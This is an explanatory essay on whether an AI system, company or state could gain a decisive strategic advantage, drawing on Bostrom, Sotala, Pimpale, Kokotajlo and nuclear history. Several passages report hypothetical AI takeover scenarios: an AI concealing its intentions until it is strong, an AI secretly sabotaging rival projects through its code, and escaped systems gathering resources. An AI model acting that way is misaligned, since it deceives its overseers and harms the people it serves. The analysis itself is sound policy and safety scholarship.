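# Does Any AI System, Company or Country Hold a Decisive Strategic Advantage, and Do Humans Still Control AI Development?

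## What would count as a decisive or a major strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2014 book about machines that might out-think people, and much writing on AI policy now relies on the idea, often without naming it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the usual assumption that an actor whose AI is far enough ahead could disempower every opponent and rule the world. A major strategic advantage is a weaker position whose holder could cause a global catastrophe but might be unable to govern whatever remained.

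The holder could be an AI system acting on its own, the company that runs it, or a state. Even if none of them holds a decisive advantage today, people may not control where AI is going, since evenly matched rivals may all be unable to stop developing it.

A model is the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developers train it on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Alignment is how closely a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field.

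### Complete world domination

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on his book. The "other" advantages could include money, territory, allies and surprise, so a holder need not win on technology alone. A state that wins a war or a company that takes over an industry falls far short of "complete" domination. According to *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), any attempt to stop an AI system that has this advantage will fail. An AI that did not yet have the advantage might hide its intentions until it did, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

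A holder could use the advantage to build a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced on everyone else. A singleton could contain many independent parties with their own aims, as a liberal state does. If it were a machine, people might hardly notice it from day to day.

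In Bostrom's account, one route to a singleton starts with a single agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and uses that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. The concept worries people mainly because the result might be stable forever. Today a badly run state's neighbours can overtake or invade it and its citizens can leave, but a bad singleton would face none of those checks.

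A strategic advantage is always relative to what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be useless for that purpose now. Likewise, no score on an ability test can show whether an AI model gives a decisive advantage. The same model might be decisive if the next-best one were ten years behind it, but have little strategic value if three competitors could release its equal next month. Much therefore depends on whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, lasts days or years.

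### Catastrophe without rule

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) argued that Bostrom's bar is too high for judging danger. An AI might launch an attack that destroyed most of humanity and be destroyed itself in the process. It would never have had a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it dominated nothing, but the outcome would still be about as bad as possible. Sotala therefore argued against considering only world takeover and proposed the major strategic advantage as a second category.

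Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a major strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously harm people across the world and kill at least ten million of them.

An AI that is mediocre at most things could still gain a major strategic advantage by being very good at one of a few dangerous ones. An AI that can take over the world because it is better than people at everything is the extreme case. Sotala calls these dangerous abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. A major advantage is also relative, because how capable the AI must be depends on the defences against it. A given skill at making pathogens is more dangerous in a world with poor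 defences against them. Catastrophe doesn't require unusual intelligence either, since, as Sotala notes, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with an ordinary human mind.

An AI might also use a major advantage sooner than a decisive one. Sotala argues that an AI bent on domination may not wait until it is sure of success, because waiting is risky when there are competitors. If two AI systems could each reach a decisive advantage given time, each has a reason to move first, even if its chances are slim, because they get worse with delay. A failed bid could kill hundreds of millions of people. It could also weaken institutions enough that the next out-of-control system would do more damage.

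The definition is awkward in two ways. Sotala gives a number for deaths but none for probability, so "sufficient to pose a risk" could cover anything from a near-certainty to a remote possibility. Also, on a plain reading, the large nuclear powers already hold a major strategic advantage, and did before modern AI models existed. For AI, then, the useful question is whether it gives this kind of power to an actor that lacked it, such as a company, a small group, or a system acting without orders.

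A decisive strategic advantage is a much higher bar than a major one, because it requires the ability to dominate, not just to destroy. A single successful attack can be enough to destroy, but the EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require being invulnerable both to existing attacks and to any that rivals might invent later.

### An AI system, a company or a state

Whether a technology is decisive can depend on who holds it. A state has territory, an army and the legal power to commandeer resources. It can also use what Pimpale calls public capabilities, weapons that remain effective when everyone knows about them, so a threat may be enough. But a decisive advantage is still very hard to achieve in a nuclear-armed world. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have one if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without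 suffering unacceptable damage in return.

A company is in a much weaker position than a country because it operates under a government's jurisdiction. Pimpale gives the example of an AI laboratory's secret drone swarm, which is valuable only while the government doesn't know about it. Pimpale thinks covert capabilities like this tend to do more harm because they are useless as threats and have to be used. Bostrom's chapter, as Grace summarises it, also distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and says that governments expecting a sudden jump in AI might monitor the leading projects or take them over. A company could therefore do all the work and still lose the advantage to a state. In the discussion below her notes, Grace similarly says that the United States might have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, but that any small group involved in the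 project would have found that hard.

For every proposed route to domination, Pimpale asks how long the actor would need to keep control of the AI. If a few hours were enough, even a single rogue employee could be a candidate, and a company's internal security would matter to world politics. If it took years of building factories and weapons, only an organisation that could survive scrutiny for that long would qualify.

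An AI system could itself hold such an advantage only if its copies pursued a common aim of their own against their users' instructions, which would take both a failure of alignment and some way to coordinate. Frontier developers sell access to their models, so many copies of one model work for different customers at the same time. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as one unit. Control of a new technology is usually divided in this way. The AI would also need resources, and Sotala notes that an escaped AI would have to gather them while its makers hunted for it.

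An AI might not have to escape, though. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI's strategic advice and becomes the dominant power in the world, helped by code from the AI that secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Google nominally holds the advantage, but Sotala classes the AI as "confined but effectively in control". The example shows how hard it could be for outsiders to tell whether the company or the AI holds the advantage.

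### Having the advantage and being willing to use it

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from choosing to use it. A government could be able to take over the world and decline to do so. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article drawn largely from Bostrom's chapter, gives reasons why people might hold back: leaders dislike staking everything on an even chance of doubling it, movements split into factions, and conquest may be gravely immoral and enormously expensive. Bostrom argues that few of these would restrain a superintelligent system, because it would be a single coherent agent without factions and might accept a gamble that no cabinet would.

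Pimpale finds this too loose for judging particular cases and offers an operational test. Under this test, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, acting alone, stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and if it has the "plausible political will" to do so.

This departs from Bostrom in two places. Pimpale replaces world domination with a freeze on rivals' progress, reasoning that an actor that can stop everyone else's progress while it advances will eventually dominate, even if AI improves over months or years rather than overnight. A freeze is easier to check than "complete world domination", and it does not require a war. An enforceable treaty that pooled AI development in one international project, with harsh penalties for countries that defected, would qualify, and the leaders of the countries in charge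 would jointly hold the advantage.

The other departure is that the definition includes willingness. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democratic government would not, so the weapon could give a decisive advantage to the group and none to the government. Including willingness makes some sense, because a plan that nobody would ever carry out is hardly a threat. But an election or a coup can change what a country is willing to do, so on Pimpale's test the country could gain or lose a decisive advantage overnight with exactly the same weapons. The problem is worse for AI systems, because the "will" of a model is largely a matter of its alignment, which nobody can yet determine with confidence. For assessing who could do what, it seems safer to follow Bostrom and treat willingness as a separate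 question about each holder.

### A test case: the American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From the end of the Second World War until 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is about the closest historical example of a decisive lead in a single technology, and the Modern War Institute notes that experts and officials regularly draw on this period when they discuss superintelligence.

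The US nuclear monopoly rested on a smaller stockpile than it appeared to. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, lists a higher independent estimate for every year.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
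|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, whose role as the law's main author had helped put the bomb under civilian control. McMahon complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Outsiders trying to judge an AI company's lead may face a similar problem.

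Some people wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Dialogue Review names the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who at times supported preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann. Several senior military men agreed with them, according to Pimpale, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Pimpale dates the opportunity for such a war from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union needed time to build bombers after it had the bomb. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, rejected the idea, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

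The United States also tried a peaceful version, the Baruch plan of 1946. It would have handed its nuclear capacity to a United Nations agency, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the American side could outvote his own. If the plan had worked, it would have come close to Pimpale's treaty case, with one body able to stop everyone else from building the weapon.

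According to Dialogue Review, a first strike by the United States would have destroyed the Soviet capacity to develop nuclear weapons. The best evidence from the time is less encouraging about whether the United States could have won by force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, 1949) was the first systematic study of whether an atomic attack would decide a war. A committee under Air Force Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon submitted it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949. The committee examined the war plan then in force, which called for attacks on 70 target areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. It assumed that every bomb would reach its target.

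Even so, they expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity temporarily by 30 to 40 percent. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and harm another 4 million. It would not by itself bring surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and it would confirm official propaganda for most Soviet citizens and strengthen their will to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would later weaken them.

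The assumption about delivery was also generous. The United States had only 50 bombs in 1948 by the official count, fewer than the number of target areas in the plan, though the NRDC puts the total at 110. A commenter on Grace's notes adds another reason for doubt, which is that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

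But the Joint Chiefs, in their draft reply to Harmon's report, pointed out that the oil industry would suffer much more than average and that so much destruction so quickly would slow any recovery. Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war economy, and wanted as many as possible ready for delivery. More important, the plan they studied was for a war that the Soviet Union had started. A government set on domination from 1945 would presumably have prepared differently. By the Department of Energy's figures, the United States built only 7 bombs in 1946 and 4 in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. If it had reached the 1948 and 1949 pace two years sooner, it could have threatened the Soviet Union with a far larger arsenal while Moscow still had no bomb of its own.

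That argument is about an advantage the United States might have acquired. With the bombs it actually had, the United States probably could not have imposed its rule on the world, and so did not meet Bostrom's definition. It more clearly failed Pimpale's test, because it lacked the will. Whether it had the ability that test requires is harder to judge, because stopping the Soviet bomb programme would have been a smaller task than conquering the Soviet Union, and Harmon's committee drew no conclusion about the programme.

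The planned offensive, at 2.7 million deaths, falls short of even Sotala's lower threshold of ten million, unless one counts the land war across Europe and Asia that would have come with it. But between 1949 and 1955, the explosive power of the American stockpile grew nearly 700-fold, from about 4 megatons to 2,880, according to the Department of Energy. Over the same years, the Soviet Union acquired its own bombs and began to acquire the means to deliver them. The United States became less likely to be able to strike it without massive retaliation, so the prospect of American domination receded even as the stockpile grew.

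## How could a lead in AI grow large enough to be decisive?

If AI systems can do much of the work of building better AI systems, a developer that is slightly ahead could improve its systems faster than its rivals and widen its lead. By contrast, the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but the first bombs did nothing to speed up the design of later ones.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking work that AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human one, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that AI development itself could speed up so much that years of advances take months or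 less. But this acceleration might speed up every project, and a decisive advantage requires one project to gain much more than the others.

### When takeoff is shorter than the gap

To argue for a single winner, Bostrom compares how far the leading project is ahead of the next one with how long takeoff lasts. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, slow if it takes many years or decades, and moderate if it falls in between. If the leader is four months ahead and takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader will finish more than three months before the second project's takeoff begins. If takeoff instead lasts ten years, the second project will go through nearly all of it alongside the leader, and several others might too.

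To see how large such gaps usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. His figures are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
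| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore thinks two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, while several are highly likely to do so in a slow takeoff. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

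All six technologies needed factories or launch sites, so they are an imperfect guide to software. Cryptography may be a closer comparison. Academics published two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known both since the early 1970s. This shows that a secret lead of several years is possible even when the advantage consists only of ideas.

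### Pulling away during takeoff

Two projects can also finish far apart even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff consists of nine relatively slow months followed by three very fast ones, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader finishes in month 12, but its rival does not reach the fast stretch until month 15. For those three months, the leader would have a superintelligent system while its rival's was still improving slowly, and Bostrom thinks this would be enough for a decisive advantage.

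The fast stretch comes from feedback. In Bostrom's model, the speed at which a system improves is the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply most of the effort at first. At a point he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world put together. If the difficulty then stays constant, and the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, its intelligence *I* follows the equation

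d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*

where *k* is a constant that reflects the difficulty. The solution is exponential growth. If improvement also gets easier as the system gets smarter, growth is faster still. Bostrom works through a case in which a system doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable.

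He offers this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, calls the argument for a fairly fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial and disagrees with it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), raises the opposite possibility, that each improvement is harder than the last. The leader would then reach the harder improvements first, and its rivals could catch up while it was stuck. Grace points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is improving about as fast.

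Bostrom accepts that imitation helps rivals catch up with a leader, but he doubts that this effect always gets stronger as the gap widens. A project that is far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because they rely on technology it does not have, just as a racing cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI system running its own project might also keep secrets better than a company, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

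### Could one project win a slow takeoff?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could come to dominate even if takeoff lasted years. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this forecast to mean that nobody would get far enough ahead to rule the world, but Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could.

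Kokotajlo argues mainly from a thought experiment in which the whole of Germany as it was in 1939 appears in the world of 1910. He guesses that Germany would have had an advantage of about 400 points over every other country combined on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead that size means winning about 90% of the time. He believes that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress now goes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

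Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could do better because it is a single organisation that would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Spying still depends on people infiltrating other organisations, so he doubts that it would speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the American bomb project, the Soviet Union needed another four years to build its own bomb. An AI project also would not have to sell its discoveries immediately. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered.

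In the scenario he sketches, the leading companies stop publishing their research but keep using everyone else's. One company is a year ahead until leaks cut its lead to six months. He writes that by then, six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. At the speed-up he started from, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lower end is far below his 30-year threshold, so the scenario requires either a faster takeoff or a longer lead.

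### Trade, leaks and the size of the world

Some commenters on the post doubted the history. One thought Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied them, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The same commenter brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan, where the serious weapons came mostly from a war that had ended in 1989. The invasion was a political defeat for the United States despite its enormous technological advantage.

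Kokotajlo also gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's population and income and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did much the same in Peru. When the conquests came up in the discussion of Grace's notes, others replied that the Spanish had help from epidemics and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too. That is a fair point about takeovers, but because the Spanish had this help, the conquests are weak evidence about how much a technological lead can do by itself.

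A harder problem is that the 30-year figure comes from large countries. One commenter pointed out that a project spending $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match it.

Christiano made a similar point in a reply that Grace published with her notes in 2014. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least a whole country or alliance, because their owners gain most by selling or sharing them. A small group with better technology will also do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

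One reader objected that a project would only have to overpower the parts of the world that matter most, such as its armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. But the required gain depends on the project's budget, and by the same reasoning a project with $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive. Christiano also agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

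In the 2019 discussion, Christiano argued that companies let others use their inventions because the income pays for more inventions. A company that hoards its discoveries gives up that income, and if AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, its backers will soon be poor compared with those who invested in its competitors. Kokotajlo granted that this would shrink the company's lead. Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could avoid the problem by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Frontier developers do much the same when they sell access to their models. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the entire AI economy and spend the money on its own secret project.

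Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed more about countries than about companies. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that gained control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had gained control of the company.

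### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he thought none of the commenters had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a leader that accelerates first gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same.

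Most projects also use other people's published work. Suppose only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90% are available to everyone. Kokotajlo likens this to a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only a little while both go much faster, so the second car is soon less than three seconds behind. If a rival would need six months to match the leader's secret ideas at the ordinary pace, it would need about 18 days at ten times that pace.

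He concluded that if the leader makes only a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. The leader could still do it if progress were concentrated. Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

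### The arithmetic of a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its AI systems double the speed of its research. Over the next year, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the original pace. A follower that never speeds up makes only 12 months of progress, so the gap grows from 6 months to 18, measured at the original pace.

Now suppose the follower gets the same speed-up when it reaches the level at which the leader got it. The follower takes six months to get there, and in that time the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress. The gap is then 12 months of ordinary progress, and it stays there because both now move at the doubled pace.

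*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It separates the gap in capability from two measures of time, so a gap of "twelve months of ordinary progress" does not mean that the follower is a year behind. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. After a year in the model, the measures differ a good deal.

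| After 12 months | Follower never speeds up | Follower speeds up after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in capability, in months of ordinary progress | 18 | 12 |
| Calendar lag | 9 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | 18 months | 6 months |

In the last column, the follower is still six months behind, like the second car, but the leader's advantage in capability has doubled because six months now contain twice as much progress. If progress sped up to ten times the ordinary pace and the follower remained six months behind, the gap would equal five years of ordinary progress. So a project can become far more powerful than its rivals without lengthening its lead in time.

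That is the sound part of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only grow. The paper quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. But in the example, the gap stops growing as soon as the follower gets the same speed-up. It would keep growing only if the leader kept accelerating or the follower never got the speed-up.

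Copying can also stop a lead from growing. Suppose the follower never speeds up its own research but copies a tenth of the gap each month. The leader still gains one month of progress on it every month, so the gap levels off at 10 months, where copying a tenth of it cancels that gain. After the first year, the gap would be about 9 months, instead of 18 without copying. In general, a lead widens only while the extra speed the leader gets from its own AI adds more progress than rivals gain by copying, stealing or rediscovering its work.

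### Could a lead of months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

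Aschenbrenner also thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself rapidly, since those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This claim is harder to support with the Gulf War comparison. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the ordinary pace. At ten times the pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, in line with his comparison, but a six-month lead would equal only five. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if the pace were 40 times the ordinary one.

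The claim about months therefore depends less on better weapons than on what the first superintelligent systems could do immediately. Aschenbrenner suggests they might hack a rival's military and shut it down. Whether a leader could turn better AI into that kind of power is a separate question.

Wu denies that superintelligence would bring dominance by itself. A system slightly below that level might still be able to resist, and the leader might not know about rivals working in secret. Even a large gap has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until 1945. During such an interval, rivals can work from the same science, and they only need to learn enough to block the leader, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate everyone. These objections show that a single winner is not inevitable, but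 not that one is unlikely, because a very fast takeoff could leave too little time for any of them to matter.

Theft could erase a lead much more abruptly than imitation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if well-resourced thieves can take a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), no developer is likely to get hugely ahead. Aschenbrenner's own account supports this. In 2024 he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their main algorithms, or eventually the weights of an automated AI researcher. China could then start its own rapid cycle of improvement, and might overtake the leader by being less careful. He also thinks a developer might have to pause for six months during takeoff to make its systems safe. A leader whose rivals could catch up in less time than that would lose its lead by pausing.

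A rival that steals the leader's model does not automatically catch up, however. It also needs enough computers to run the model and, according to *Against racing to AGI*, the skill to use and improve it. When a reader of Grace's notes asked why a rival could not just run the leader's code, another reader replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Bostrom thinks a project could take many months to switch to a better approach, even if it was watching the leader closely.

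The case for a decisive lead thus depends on the leader's acceleration coming mainly from its own AI systems rather than from published research, and on the leader keeping those systems secure until it is too far ahead to stop. The case against depends on rivals using what they learn or steal quickly enough to prevent such a lead. If the leader were working at ten times the ordinary pace, it would make ten years of ordinary progress in the year a rival might need to get a stolen model working.

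## What could stop a leader from turning AI into domination?

A developer with far better AI than its rivals would still have to turn it into power over people who do not want to obey. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides this process into steps, any of which can fail. A country has to develop and deploy good AI, gain a specific advantage from it, and have a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage leads to success against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. The study considers eight types of advantage, using examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. According to the study, AI will probably be decisive in only a limited number of cases, because of bottlenecks outside AI, countermeasures, and leads that may be small and brief. In some cases, better AI will make little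 difference or even do harm.

CSET sorts theories of victory into six categories. Dominance, in which a strong competitor imposes its will on a weak one, has been the main American approach to AI. Others include cooperation, which shares the gains, and denial, which only keeps opponents from reaching their goals. A country that is behind may therefore be able to deny the leader a victory without overtaking it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, also from 2026, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches skilled people at every kind of mental work.

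*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military success. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving every rival at the holder's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, so any route to domination has to overcome nuclear deterrence.

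### What nuclear retaliation depends on

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. A small part of an arsenal is therefore enough to deter an attack if it survives, so an attacker has to destroy almost all of it.

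According to Pimpale, deterrence depends on three assumptions, and a decisive advantage has to make at least one of them false. A country's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, and an attack that killed them all might prevent that. Enough weapons must survive to carry out the order. Retaliation must also hurt the attacker in a way it cares about, and it might not if the attacker had good missile defences or enough shelters for its population.

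*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what a disarming attack would have to achieve all at once. It would have to stop the other side from launching on warning, that is, as soon as its sensors detect an attack. It would have to find and destroy every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, and hit each underground silo almost directly. Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

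Silos do not move, so an attacker knows where they are. China and Russia also have mobile launchers that they can disperse in a crisis, but the United States, Britain and France do not. Submarines matter so much because they are extremely hard to find, though easy to destroy once found. Pimpale says that each can carry hundreds of warheads. Suppose a country has ten at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

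### Could AI find and destroy a whole arsenal?

Pimpale thinks AI could make such an attack realistic by the mid-2030s, mainly by making military hardware cheaper. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and in clear weather, laser sensors in orbit can detect a stationary one up to 200 metres deep. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. The same radar satellites could track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

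All this depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the interceptor's cost tenfold, which would make it equal to the missile's. A hundredfold cut, to $100,000, would give the advantage to the side building interceptors. Equal costs might still be enough for an attacker that had already destroyed most of the other side's missiles on the ground.

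Even a tenfold cost reduction looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration takes 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where AI can replace some engineers but not welding or raw materials. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, because paperwork and security clearances raise their cost, and on components. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

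Others doubt that even superintelligence would be enough for domination. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a state can protect its nuclear command systems from hackers by cutting them off from outside networks. It also considers an attack in which a swarm of miniature drones blocks missile launchers with small explosions, and says this could still leave dozens of warheads usable.

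In the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss three ways AI might remove second-strike capability: finding and destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, disabling command networks, and improving missile defence. The title implies that AI will probably not succeed, but they said that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate".

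AI might also help a defender hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", improving military deception so that no attacker could be sure where all the weapons were. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible superweapon that would erode deterrence by masking an attacker's intentions. AI could do both, but deception probably favours the defender, because an attacker has to locate every launcher at the same moment and the defender only needs to keep it unsure about a few.

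A state also cannot rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent, even if it tests each interceptor and satellite separately. Building these systems would take years, and rivals would see much of the work. The United States, for example, plans to launch the first satellite in its own radar constellation only in 2028. A threatened country could meanwhile build more missiles and submarines. Pimpale agrees that this buildup would work for a while but thinks a leader with much cheaper production could eventually build faster than its rival.

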